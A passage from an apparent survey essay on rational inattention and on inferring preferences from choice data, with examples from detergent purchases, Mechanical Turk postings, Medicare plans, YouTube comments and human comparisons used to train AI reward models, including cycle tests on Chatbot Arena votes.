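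*Essays in Consumer Choice and Consumer Demand* (Joo, 2018) examines shoppers who buy a large pack of laundry detergent when a smaller pack of the same product costs less per ounce. Such purchases make up 6.25 percent of US detergent sales by value. The shoppers may not have noticed the better price, or they may prefer large packs, for example because they want to shop less often. The preferences we infer from their purchases therefore depend on which model we choose.

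Joo estimated a rational inattention model in which each household has its own preferred package size. A purchase counted as a mistake if the shelf held a smaller pack with both a lower price per ounce and a higher estimated value per ounce. Joo classified 40 percent of the purchases as mistakes and attributed the other 60 percent to taste. This roughly agrees with earlier surveys, in which about half of shoppers knew that they were paying more per ounce. An analyst who assumed full attention would have inferred that all these shoppers prefer large packs. Two other studies assumed instead that all such purchases were due to a lack of information.

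### Online job postings

In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Hanqi Wang analyzes workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Workers see the reward immediately but may not know how hard they would find the task. The data cover 137 postings in 35 groups, each made up of similar tasks that one employer offered at different rewards.

Some postings give the exact task and workload, while others contain little more than "complete a survey." Wang estimated a separate λ for each kind of description. It was 0.0033 when the posting specified both the task and the workload, and 0.0134 when it specified neither. The difference is in the expected direction, but the 95 percent confidence interval for both estimates runs from 0 to 8, so the data don't establish that clear descriptions lower the cost of information.

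At the estimated information costs, 2.6 percent of the workers who see a posting take the job. If information were free, the model predicts that 12.9 percent would. Many workers who pass over a job might therefore like it if they investigated, but an analyst using the Boltzmann model would infer that they dislike it. This result is also very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the 10-point increase runs from −4 to 15 points and Wang had to assume how many workers saw each posting.

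The estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of tastes. Workers appeared inattentive when Wang let the data determine the distribution's shape. With a Cardell distribution, the family that Brown and Jeon use, the estimated λ was zero for every kind of posting, as if all workers were fully informed. The flexible version fits better. Brown and Jeon's estimate is probably less sensitive to this assumption, because they can compare two costs that should matter equally. In their simulations, it stayed accurate even when people's priors followed a normal distribution.

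### Choices in surveys

Companies often measure preferences by varying the features of products and asking people to choose between them. Turlo and colleagues simulated rationally inattentive respondents to such a survey and examined what an analyst would infer from their choices. Because the respondents were simulated, the results show how inference can go wrong, not how people actually behave.

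In one simulation, 1,000 respondents each made 20 choices between buying a product and buying nothing. They saw the list price immediately but had to make an effort to work out the discount. A dollar of discount was worth as much to them as a dollar off the list price. Turlo and colleagues fitted three models to the choices.

| Model | Value of a price dollar relative to a discount dollar (truth: 1) | Value of the brand in units of price (truth: 2.5) | Fit (log marginal density, higher is better) |
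|---|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | 1 (assumed) | 2.5 | −2,530 |
| Boltzmann with separate weights | 2.1 | 3.0 | −2,620 |
| Boltzmann with equal weights | 1 (assumed) | 2.5 | −4,558 |

The Boltzmann model with separate weights for list price and discount fits far better than the one with equal weights, but it doubles the importance of the list price relative to the discount and overstates the brand's value by a fifth. The equal-weight model predicts choices badly but recovers the brand's value almost exactly, because the respondents do value the list price and the discount equally. An analyst who chose between the models by fit alone would therefore choose the one with less accurate values.

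Rational inattention also predicts that a hidden discount will matter most when the visible price leaves the buyer undecided, and researchers could test this on real respondents. If a car costs $20,000 at one dealer, a buyer may look into possible discounts at another dealer asking $20,500, but probably not at one asking $25,000. In a Boltzmann model with fixed weights, by contrast, a given discount changes the log odds by the same amount at any price.

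Another prediction concerns surveys in which respondents make, say, twenty choices and receive the product from only one of them, selected at random. Turlo and colleagues show that this random selection has the same effect on attention as multiplying λ by twenty. Respondents would then ignore features that they would check in a shop, even if their tastes were the same.

### Fixed types of decision-maker

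The U-shape in the Medicare data could also come from a mix of different types of people, none of whom adjust their attention. Suppose half of people always choose the lowest premium, and the other half follow a Boltzmann model based on total cost, with β = 0.01 per dollar. They choose between plan A and plan B. Plan A's premium is $100 lower, and the two plans are equally likely to have the lower out-of-pocket cost.

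| Difference in out-of-pocket costs | Chance that premium choosers pick the cheaper plan | Chance that Boltzmann choosers pick the cheaper plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | 72% | 86% |
| $150 | 50% | 77% | 64% |
| $500 | 50% | 99% | 74% |

The average is U-shaped even though nobody looks more closely when the stakes rise. Comparing each person with themselves doesn't rule this out, because the average within-person change would show the same pattern. The value of an out-of-pocket dollar is also unclear, because the premium choosers would make the same choices whether they didn't know about drug bills or didn't care about them.

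Researchers would need many choices by the same person at different stakes to separate this explanation from rational inattention. If types are fixed, each person's success rate should either fall or rise with the stakes, and only the average should be U-shaped. Brown and Jeon found that the premium's weight falls as the same person's stakes rise, which is some evidence against fixed types. But they estimated the weight with a single Boltzmann formula for the whole population, which would be wrong if people did have fixed types.

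### Plans that people never consider

In consideration-set models, people compare only some of the available options but know what those are worth. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, show how to detect this limited consideration from how demand responds to changes in the options. Suppose a person enrolled in one plan could switch to another. In the Boltzmann model, raising the current plan's premium by $100 has the same effect as lowering the rival's by $100, because both change the gap equally. A person who never looks at other plans can notice only the first change. The difference between the two responses shows how often people consider the alternative.

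Abaluck and Adams-Prassl checked their method in a lab experiment where they knew which options people considered. They then applied it to a policy that would automatically move Medicare enrollees to cheaper drug plans unless they opted out. Models in which people consider every plan predict that the policy would have little effect, because people would opt out to avoid the trouble of switching. In their model with inattention, moving everyone still had negligible benefits on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 had large benefits.

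Asymmetric responses are evidence against full attention, but they don't show that people choose their attention optimally. Rational inattention can also lead people to ignore some options entirely, but which options they ignore should change when the reasons for ignoring them change. In another simulation by Turlo and colleagues, buyers never choose the least attractive of four brands, even when a discount on that brand alone makes it the best option. When their favorite brand is withdrawn, they start to check the least attractive brand and often choose it. A model with fixed chances of considering each brand would not predict that they start checking. Brown and Jeon's model can't be used for this test, because its assumptions about priors give every plan some chance of being chosen.

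Prices and choices alone are not always enough to tell whether buyers differ in their tastes or in what they notice. Patel (2025) models buyers who all have the same tastes but notice only goods priced below a personal threshold. Their choices overlap with those in an important class of random utility models, in which people notice everything but have different tastes.

Records of what people look at would help show whether attention responds to the stakes. Medicare's website has a tool that estimates out-of-pocket costs from the drugs a person enters. If attention responds to the stakes, the same person should use the tool more in years when their plans differ more in cost. Under fixed types, their use of it should not depend on the stakes. An experiment could also show a random group of enrollees the total cost of every plan. If they then gave premiums and out-of-pocket costs equal weight,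 that would support Brown and Jeon's assumption. If they still gave premiums much more weight, at least part of the difference would probably reflect their preferences.

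## What choice data can and cannot identify

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If two sets of values predict the same choices, more choices of the same kind can't distinguish them. An analyst who assumes nothing about how values lead to choices can make any values fit. Even under rational inattention, choices depend jointly on a person's values, prior beliefs and unit cost of information (λ), so an analyst who sees only the choices has to assume or observe something else. Brown and Jeon, for example, could estimate λ from Medicare choices only because they assumed that people care equally about a dollar of drug bills and a dollar of premium.

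### One person in two states

Recall the person choosing between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky option worth 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. With λ = 0.5 and a belief of g = 0.4 that the state is good, they pick the risky option 52 percent of the time in the good state and 13 percent in the bad one. Suppose an analyst knows these two frequencies exactly, but not the person's values, beliefs or λ. Under the Shannon model,

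ln[π(risky|ω)/π(safe|ω)] = [v(risky,ω) − v(safe,ω)]/λ + ln[π(risky)/π(safe)]

The left-hand side is the log odds of picking the risky option in state ω. The right-hand side is the value gap divided by λ, plus the default tendency.

Data from one state cannot separate the gap from the default tendency. In the good state, the log odds of choosing the risky option are 0.07. The true gap is 1.00 and the true default tendency is −0.93, but a gap of 0.07 with no default tendency fits equally well. A gap of −1.00 with a default tendency of 1.07 fits equally well too, and would mean that the risky option is worse and the person picks it because it looked good beforehand.

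In the bad state the log odds are −1.93. The default tendency depends only on what the person believed before looking, so it is the same in both states and cancels when the analyst subtracts these log odds from those in the good state. The result is 2.00, so the payoff gap between the options is larger by 2λ in the good state. Kristensen and Zhu turn this into a formula for λ. If the analyst knows that the risky option is worth 1 more in the good state, λ must be 1/2.00 = 0.5. Without that knowledge, a payoff difference of 10 with λ = 5 fits the choices just as well.

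The analyst also needs the default tendency to compare the two options within a state. This tendency depends on the overall probability of choosing the risky option, which is the average of the two frequencies weighted by the person's beliefs. The table shows what the analyst would infer from the same choices under different assumptions about those beliefs. The last column also assumes that the analyst knows the values of the safe option (0.5) and of the risky option in the bad state (0), which is enough to determine λ.

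| Belief g attributed to the person | Default tendency | Gap in the good state | Gap in the bad state | Inferred value of the risky option in the good state (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.35 | 1.43λ | −0.57λ | 1.74 |
| 0.4 (correct) | −0.93 | 1.00λ | −1.00λ | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.57 | 0.64λ | −1.36λ | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.31λ | −1.69λ | 0.59 |

Someone who takes the risky option this rarely must value it little if they expect the good state, but highly if they expect the bad one.

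In every row the risky option is better in the good state and worse in the bad one. This holds for any g, because nobody makes the effort to tell two states apart unless they would choose differently in them. But it requires the person to consider only these two states possible. If they also think a third state is possible, and it never occurs in the data, their overall probability of choosing the risky option could be anything, and the analyst can no longer tell which option is better in either state.

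### Ranges of values from weak assumptions

The Shannon model is a strong assumption, and laboratory evidence counts against it. An analyst can assume less, but then gets a range of possible values instead of a single number.

*Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information* (Gualdani and Sinha, 2020) assumes only that people update their beliefs correctly and then pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the idea behind the no-improving-action-switches condition. It makes no assumption about what people learn or why.

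Suppose the analyst knows that g = 0.4, the safe option is worth 0.5, and the risky option is worth 0 in the bad state. Let x be the risky option's unknown value in the good state. When the person picks the risky option, the state is good 73 percent of the time, so 0.73x must be at least 0.5. When they pick the safe option, the state is good 27 percent of the time, so 0.27x must be at most 0.5. Therefore x lies between 0.68 and 1.86.

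This range is wide, but it excludes the Boltzmann model's answer. An analyst using that model would infer from the bad state that β is 3.85, and then from the good state that x is 0.52. If x were 0.52, the person would do better by always taking the safe option.

Gualdani and Sinha's method also works when the analyst doesn't observe the state. For each candidate set of values, a linear program checks whether some pattern of information could have produced the choices. In their simulations, the width of the range of values that passed this check depended on what people really knew, and a wrong assumption about people's information could lead to estimates far from the true values.

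They also applied the method to a survey of British voters after the 2017 general election. In their model, voters know how far each party is from their own position on a few popular issues, but may be uncertain about the candidates' qualities and the parties' positions on less publicized issues. Several conclusions about voters' preferences followed if the researchers assumed voters had full information about these uncertain matters, or none, but were no longer clear when they dropped both assumptions. Nobody knows the voters' true preferences, so this doesn't show which assumption is right, but it does show that the assumption affects what researchers can infer from real people's choices.

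The range narrows if the analyst also assumes that people choose their attention optimally, given some cost. Vikram Krishnamurthy's monograph, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents Caplin and Dean's two consistency conditions as a method for inferring values. The analyst needs state-dependent choice data from at least two environments, because any attention cost fits the data from only one. The rewards must differ between the environments, while the person's prior and attention cost stay the same.

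The unknowns are the person's values and attention costs in each environment. The two conditions are linear inequalities in these unknowns, so a computer can check whether a solution exists. Every solution explains the data equally well.

In the example, suppose the analyst also observes the person when the safe option is worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the person picks the risky option 17 percent of the time in the good state and 3 percent in the bad one. If we assume only that the person uses their information well, x must be between 0.74 and 1.65. If we also assume that they choose their attention optimally, the upper limit falls to 1.44. If x were above 1.44, the person could have earned more in total by swapping the attention they gave to the two problems.

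The ranges are this narrow only because the analyst already knows every value except one. In Dean and Neligh's incentive experiment, students were right 67 percent of the time at the lowest reward and 75 percent at the highest. An analyst who didn't know the rewards could infer only that the second was at least as large as the first. The true ratio was 19, but a ratio of 1.01 or 1,000 would also satisfy the inequalities. Requiring the inequalities to hold by some margin, as the monograph suggests, rules out equal rewards, but any ratio above 1 still meets that requirement if both rewards are large enough.

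### The YouTube study

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied these conditions to a large human dataset. They divided videos into segments by category, such as news or sports, or by using a neural network to cluster videos with similar thumbnails and descriptions. They treated each segment's viewers, about 3,500 people per group, as a single decision-maker. The state was a video's popularity, measured by views, and the action was the group's response, measured by the number of comments and by likes and dislikes.

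Most groups' behavior was consistent with rational inattention, including a version whose cost was based on Rényi mutual information, a generalization of Shannon's measure. The researchers concluded that people prefer to comment on videos that seem popular. They also used the inferred utilities to predict how groups would respond to other videos and reported that the predictions were accurate.

This shows that the method works on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about what viewers value. A video with more views would collect more comments even if every viewer were equally likely to comment, so the inferred preference for popular videos may partly reflect audience size. A group of 3,500 people also has no single prior or attention cost. As in the balls task, a Boltzmann chooser with constant β would also pass the test.

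To use this method, an AI system would have to know the true state each time the person chose. It would also have to observe the person under different rewards while their beliefs and the difficulty of finding out the state stayed the same. An experimenter can arrange this, but two segments of YouTube differ in many ways besides their rewards.

### Exact values when the prior is known

*Inverse rational inattention* (Zhu, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Boston University, shows how the analyst can replace the range with nearly exact values, given the Shannon cost and a known prior. For each candidate utility, the analyst calculates the highest payoff, net of information costs, that a person with that utility could achieve, then subtracts the net payoff that the observed behavior would give them. This shortfall is never negative, and it is zero only if the observed behavior is optimal for the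 candidate utility, so the analyst looks for the utility with the smallest shortfall.

If the person sometimes chooses every option, the solution is unique except that the analyst can add any constant to the values of all options in a given state. Formally, u₁ and u₂ predict the same choices if

u₂(a,ω) = u₁(a,ω) + C(ω)

for every option a. The method also recovers utility only in units of λ. The constants don't affect which option is best in a given state, but they do affect comparisons between states. An investor's trades can reveal whether they prefer stocks or bonds in a recession, but not how much they dislike recessions. This is harmless for a program that only picks investments, but not for one whose actions could make a recession more likely.

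The analyst can determine the constants with an anchor action, an option whose value is known in every state. Zhu suggests a portfolio of only risk-free assets, and the safe option is the anchor in the running example. With g = 0.4 known, the analyst recovers gaps of exactly 1.00λ and −1.00λ.

An analyst can learn much less from choice data about options that the person never chooses. At g = 0.25, the person always takes the safe option. If the analyst knows that λ = 0.5 and that the risky option is worth 0 in the bad state, the optimality conditions imply that it is worth at most 1.03 in the good state, but they set no lower limit. An AI system should therefore conclude that the risky option didn't look worth investigating, not that the person would dislike it.

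Zhu tested the method on simulated behavior, including that of investors whose utilities were known, and it recovered those utilities very well. The intended application is robo-advising, in which software manages people's investments. Such services usually assess clients' attitude to risk with a questionnaire, but Zhu proposes to infer it from their past trades. However, real clients' beliefs about the market when they traded are unknown, and as the table of beliefs shows, pessimism about an option can produce the same choices as placing a low value on it.

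In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) avoid this problem by fixing the utility in advance. Their method, inverse bounded rational control, assumes a decision-maker should be pursuing a given goal and infers how they fall short of it, such as through inflexible habits or overly optimistic beliefs. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated diagnoses and records of real patients tested for Alzheimer's disease. The method is useful for auditing doctors whose goal is clear, but it cannot reveal what someone values.

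### When the person's beliefs are unknown

Kristensen and Zhu (Ruolei Zhu, not the Zhu who wrote the thesis) study what an analyst can still learn when people's priors are unknown and may be wrong. They divide an option's value into a visible part, which people know before looking, and a hidden part, which people have to investigate. In the Medicare example, the premium is visible and the drug bills are hidden. The analyst observes features of both parts.

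The hidden part of an option's value is easier to interpret than a visible feature, like a Medicare premium, because a visible feature also changes the default tendency. For the safe and risky options with g = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the log odds of picking the risky option fall by 0.20 for every 0.1 drop in the hidden part of its value. A visible fee of 0.1 on the risky option lowers them by 1.01. Of this, 0.20 comes from the money and 0.81 comes from the person being more inclined to take the safe option before they look.

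The effect of the fee also depends on what the person expects to find. If they thought the risky option would be worth −0.5 or 1.5, instead of 0 or 1, the same fee would lower the log odds by only 0.35, because looking would be more worthwhile. An analyst who doesn't know these beliefs can't tell how much of the reaction to a visible fee reflects the value of money.

In the simplest case, people with the same observed characteristics have the same values and the same λ. Kristensen and Zhu prove that choices among three or more options then identify both λ and how hidden features affect value, whatever people's priors are. The analyst must set a zero point and a unit of measurement, and people must choose each option at least some of the time. The proof requires at least three options because it compares effects between them. In the Shannon model, raising the hidden value of option a reduces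 the probability of choosing b exactly as much as raising the hidden value of b reduces the probability of choosing a. This symmetry lets the analyst put the features of different options on a common scale.

In reality, people also differ in ways that the analyst doesn't observe, and fewer of the results survive.

| Quantity | If people differ only in observed ways | If they also differ in unobserved ways |
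|---|---|---|
| Value of hidden features | Identified without knowing the prior | Identified without knowing the prior |
| Unit cost of information λ | Identified without knowing the prior | Identified if the analyst already knows part of how λ varies |
| Value of visible features | Identified if the analyst knows the prior, otherwise only under strong restrictions | Identified under further restrictions if the prior is partly known and otherwise correct, or close enough to the truth |
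| The prior itself | Identified once the analyst has recovered everything else | No result, and little hope of one |

The strong restrictions in the third row require the analyst to know part of the formula that relates visible features to value and to set a separate unit of measurement for each option. Kristensen and Zhu call this "a very weak identification result."

They measure how far beliefs are from the truth by the largest difference between the probability a person gives to any event and its true probability. Someone who thinks g is 0.25 when it is 0.6 is off by 0.35. The largest error the analyst can tolerate depends on how strongly choices respond to visible features and on how people differ, so there is no universal limit.

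These results are theoretical, and Kristensen and Zhu don't test them on human or simulated choices. To apply them, an AI system would need a record of every option's hidden features, including features the person never discovered. It would also need to know which features the person could see from the start, which they had to investigate, and which made investigating easier or harder. Kristensen and Zhu assume the analyst knows this classification, and they are not aware of any results on how to learn it from data. A feature can also be hidden from one person and visible to another. For example, someone who had a drug plan last year already knows a good deal about its bills.

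### Varying the payoff and the cost of information

Sometimes the hidden part of an option's value is personal, and the analyst can't observe it either. For example, a worker offered four dollars to transcribe a recording may not know how hard they would find the accent. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Wang proves that choices can still identify people's values and information costs if two things vary independently. One must change the visible payoff, such as the wage, and the other must change λ, such as the clarity of the job description.

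For a given clarity of description, the share of workers who take the job rises with the wage. The proof treats this curve as the distribution of a "switch point," the implied lowest wage a worker would accept. Suppose half of workers would find a task $1 more pleasant than average and the other half $1 less pleasant. If finding out takes almost no effort, half switch at $1 below the average switch point and half at $1 above. If workers can't easily tell which group they belong to, they behave more alike and their switch points are closer together.

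| λ in dollars | Range of switch points around their average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | ±$1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.50 | ±$0.66 | $0.47 |
| 1.00 | ±$0.43 | $0.27 |

Let V be the variance of the switch points and δ the value of an extra dollar of wages, with the unit of value chosen so that personal tastes have a variance of 1. Let C be the covariance between the switch point and the log odds of taking the job at that wage. Wang shows that

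δ²·V + 2·δ·λ·C = 1

When λ is close to zero, the second term disappears and V is at its largest. The analyst therefore finds the level of clarity at which V is largest and calculates δ = 1/√V. Solving the equation for λ then gives the cost of information at every other level of clarity. Finally, the analyst can recover the whole distribution of tastes by removing the noise that inattention adds.

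The theorem requires that some descriptions take almost no effort to understand. Suppose instead that λ is 0.50 even for the clearest ones. The analyst would then mistake the standard deviation of $0.47 for the true spread of tastes, and would overestimate how much workers value a dollar, relative to their tastes, by a factor of 2.1.

Wang's theorem also assumes that workers know how tastes are distributed, although not their own taste for the particular task. Wang therefore assumes more than Kristensen and Zhu, whose results on hidden features allow for mistaken beliefs. The theorem further assumes that clearer descriptions don't go with better jobs, which could fail if employers who write clearly also design easier tasks. Researchers can partly check this assumption, because the theorem implies that the average switch point should be the same at every level of clarity. If clearer descriptions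 came with more pleasant tasks, workers would accept those tasks at lower wages on average.

In theory, the analyst doesn't need to observe every wage. As long as information has some cost, the acceptance curve is smooth enough that its shape over any range of wages where some workers accept and others decline determines the rest of the curve. With real data, small errors within that range could become large ones outside it, and Wang's estimator does not extrapolate this way.

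Wang applied the estimator to real choices on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The estimated λ was lowest, and close to zero, for postings that specified both the task and the workload. This is consistent with the requirement that some descriptions let people get information with almost no effort, but it doesn't confirm it, because the proof that the estimator works assumes this.

An AI system could collect better data by running an experiment that separately varies the stakes of a choice and how much help people get in understanding the options, up to the point where the consequences are obvious. Ordinary records of which of two options someone preferred contain neither kind of variation.

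## Human comparisons used to train AI systems

To train language models, companies collect judgments from people who read a prompt and two answers and say which answer is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each answer a score, and engineers adjust the network to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe another common method, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that each pair typically appears only once in large datasets, so it is hard to learn from the choices alone how strong a preference is.

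### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing separates three things that the Bradley–Terry model combines. When people compare answers i and j, the log odds of choosing i are

ℓ(i,j) = η(i,j) + β(i,j)·[R(i) − R(j)]

R is the deliberative reward. The attention multiplier β(i,j) measures how strongly the reward gap affects people's judgments and can differ from pair to pair. The default tendency η(i,j) covers anything other than worth that attracts people to answer i, such as its screen position or format. In the Bradley–Terry model, η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

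Under this formula, a pair of nearly equal answers can produce the same votes as a pair with a large difference that few people notice. Suppose two poems differ in reward by 0.1, and readers fully notice the difference (β = 1). Two medical answers differ by 2 because one recommends a dangerous dose, but few readers check doses (β = 0.05). The log odds are 0.1 in both cases, so 52.5 percent of people choose the better answer. A Bradley–Terry reward model infers a gap of 0.1 for both pairs, so a language model trained with it receives only 0.1 more reward for getting the dose right.

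Helping people check answers should change their votes on the medical answers but not on the poems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers some evidence of this. People and language models relabeled comparisons whose correct labels humans had already verified. On objective tasks, people without language-model tools matched the verified labels 81 percent of the time, while people and language models working together matched them 87 percent. On the other tasks, the figures were 76 and 77 percent. This is consistent with unaided people missing errors they could have caught by checking, although the language models also did some of the judging.

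### The cycle test

If one score per answer explains the votes, the log odds of A over B plus the log odds of B over C must equal the log odds of A over C, because B's score cancels. The log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A must therefore sum to zero.

Xing also proves the converse when comparisons connect all the answers. If every cycle sums to zero, suitable scores exist. One answer's score can be set to 0, and each other answer's score is then the sum of the log odds along any path from it to that answer. Every path gives the same score, because two paths with different totals would form a cycle with a nonzero sum.

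Uneven attention usually breaks this rule, and the fitted scores can then rank the answers wrongly even if most people judge every pair correctly. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies. The log odds are ε for A over B, 5ε for B over C and ε for A over C, where ε is a small positive number. The sum around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, rather than zero, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

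When log odds are small, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same as least squares. If people compare the three pairs equally often, C's score is 0, and x and y are the scores of A and B, the fit minimizes

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B ranks above A. B's large majority over C raises B's score more than A's two narrow majorities raise A's.

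The reversal also occurs when the log odds are not especially small. In the table, where ε = 0.4, the exact Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98 and B 1.11.

| Pair | True reward gap | Attention multiplier | Share choosing the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

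Votes like these could arise if B and C were identical except for one obvious mistake, while A took a different approach that was hard to compare with either. The result also depends on how often people compare each pair. When the log odds are small, the fit ranks A above B if people compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

Passing the cycle test doesn't show that the scores are right. Suppose people prefer long answers, and each answer's length adds a fixed amount to its log odds in every comparison. The log odds still pass the test, but the fitted scores include the length bonus. If β is 0.5, a padded answer worth 1 less than a concise one loses 0.5 in log odds. If its extra length adds 0.8, its score is 0.3 higher than the concise answer's.

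### What more votes can and cannot settle

Even if we knew the log odds of every pair exactly, we could not determine the rewards. For any rewards and any multipliers, we can reproduce all the votes by choosing the default tendencies

η(i,j) = ℓ(i,j) − β(i,j)·[R(i) − R(j)]

The true rewards in the example could therefore be 0, 1 and 2 instead of 2, 1 and 0. If we assume no default tendencies, the majority shows which answer is better but not by how much. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the comparisons just as well as 2, 1 and 0 if the multipliers for the two pairs containing A are smaller.

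When one person chooses between the same options in two states, the default tendency is the same in both and cancels. In the comparisons used to train AI systems, each pair of options can have its own default tendency η and its own multiplier β, so the default tendencies don't cancel. A larger neural network or a Bayesian prior over rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the votes depend only on the total η + β·ΔR, where ΔR is the reward gap.

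If there are no default tendencies and the analyst knows β, more votes do help, but low attention greatly increases the number required. Suppose one of two answers is better by δ, and we want to know which. When βδ is small, the probability that a vote is correct is about 1/2 + βδ/4. The share of n votes has a random error of about 1/(2√n), so n must be at least on the order of 1/(β²δ²) before the majority becomes informative. Xing proves that no method can get around this. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below α, we need at least

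n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With δ = 1 and a 5 percent chance of error, the lower limit is 324 votes if β is 0.1 and 32,400 if β is 0.01. A simple majority vote would need about 1,100 votes if β is 0.1.

Doubling attention is therefore worth as much as quadrupling the number of votes, so it would make sense to pay up to four times as much for each judgment if the person then gave it twice as much attention. Choosing the questions cleverly does not make up for inattention. If the votes on a pair are nearly even because β is almost zero, each new vote is like a coin flip and reveals almost nothing about the reward. Yet analysts often treat nearly even pairs as the most informative, because the next vote is hardest to predict.

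### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing tested whether real votes contain cycles, using data from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models. Xing gave each model a single score instead of scoring each answer separately. The data contained 57,477 comparisons, of which 31 percent were ties. Xing excluded the ties and every pair of models with fewer than 100 votes, leaving 15,001 votes across 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

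Random variation makes cycle sums differ from zero even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Xing therefore fitted that model to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets of the same size. The cyclic share is the fraction of the squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes, that no set of scores can reproduce. It was 4.2 percent in the real votes and averaged 2.5 percent in the simulations (p = 0.008).

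The votes therefore don't fit a single score per model, but the misfit is small: the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, after allowing for random variation. The result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200, but counting ties as half a win for each side raises the p-value to 0.06.

Pooling people or prompts can also create cycles. Suppose three equal-sized groups know exactly what every answer is worth to them. The first ranks the models A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Everyone is fully attentive and consistent, but the cycle sum is about 2.1. Pooling prompts could have the same effect if some models are better at code and others at stories.

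Xing acknowledges this and also compared kinds of prompts. The cyclic share was 8.1 percent for coding, with 4.5 percent expected from noise (p = 0.088), and 4.1 percent for creative writing, with 2.9 percent expected. Xing considers this order suggestive because code is hard to judge. However, mathematics showed no excess over noise, although its answers can also be hard to check. The data show that one score per model is not enough, but they don't show that limited attention is the reason.

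### The link to rational inattention

Xing describes the formula for the votes as "motivated by rather than derived from" rational inattention. The formula holds exactly if everyone who compares two answers has the same prior, values and λ, and sometimes chooses each answer. It is then the Matějka–McKay formula with an attention multiplier of 1/λ. But actual vote totals combine the choices of people with different beliefs and information costs, and the average of their choice probabilities generally doesn't follow the same formula.

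In the theory, the default tendency also changes with λ. In the earlier example, a person believes that a risky option has a 40 percent chance of being better than a safe one. If λ doubles from 0.5 to 1, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1, and the default tendency for the risky option moves from −0.93 to −2.29. This happens because a person who looks less closely relies more on what they already believed. If λ is above about 1.23, they stop looking and always choose the safe option. Xing's formula allows any combination of η and β, so it can fit more patterns of votes than rational inattention but predicts less.

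Uneven attention also requires a different λ for each pair. With a single λ, the Shannon model gives every pair the same multiplier, and only default tendencies could produce cycles. λ plausibly differs, since students in the balls task found 60 red balls easier to judge than 51 when the reward was the same. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports similar evidence from people choosing between streams of payments. When given the same problem again, they changed their choice about 5 percent of the time in the easiest problems and about four times as often in the hardest. Differences in taste between people can't explain this, because the study compares each person's choices with their own earlier ones. But its measure of difficulty depends partly on how far apart the options are in value, so some problems may have been hard only because the options were close in value.

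Labeling data also differs from choosing for oneself, because a paid annotator doesn't have to follow the medical advice they select, whereas a diner has to eat the meal they choose. Xing assumes that the annotator's payoff reflects the criterion the company cares about. If the company pays the same for every label, an annotator who doesn't personally care has little reason to look for a hidden error, even if finding it would be easy.

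### Response times and gaze

Votes alone cannot separate the reward gap from attention, so researchers have looked for additional measurements. Xing reanalyzed an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters made one bar closer by up to three levels, so they knew the size of the gap. A gap of one level added 0.45 to the log odds of a correct choice for the least sensitive person, who would be right about 61 percent of the time, and 2.70 for the most sensitive, who would be right about 94 percent of the time.

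A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the choice did but still little for a quantity with four possible values. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

The experiment also recorded where people looked. For a given gap, looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one level of quality. Looking may have made people favor that bar, or they may have looked longer at the bar they were already going to choose.

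This experiment doesn't show that response times can distinguish a small difference from a large one that is hard to see, because larger differences in angle were also easier to see. The participants were also judging angles, which is quite different from reading two long answers.

Methods that use response times usually rely on the drift-diffusion model. A person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches b, where they choose the first option, or −b, where they choose the second. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v equal to the value gap, so strong preferences produce fast choices. The log odds of choosing the first option are 2bv, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the response times.

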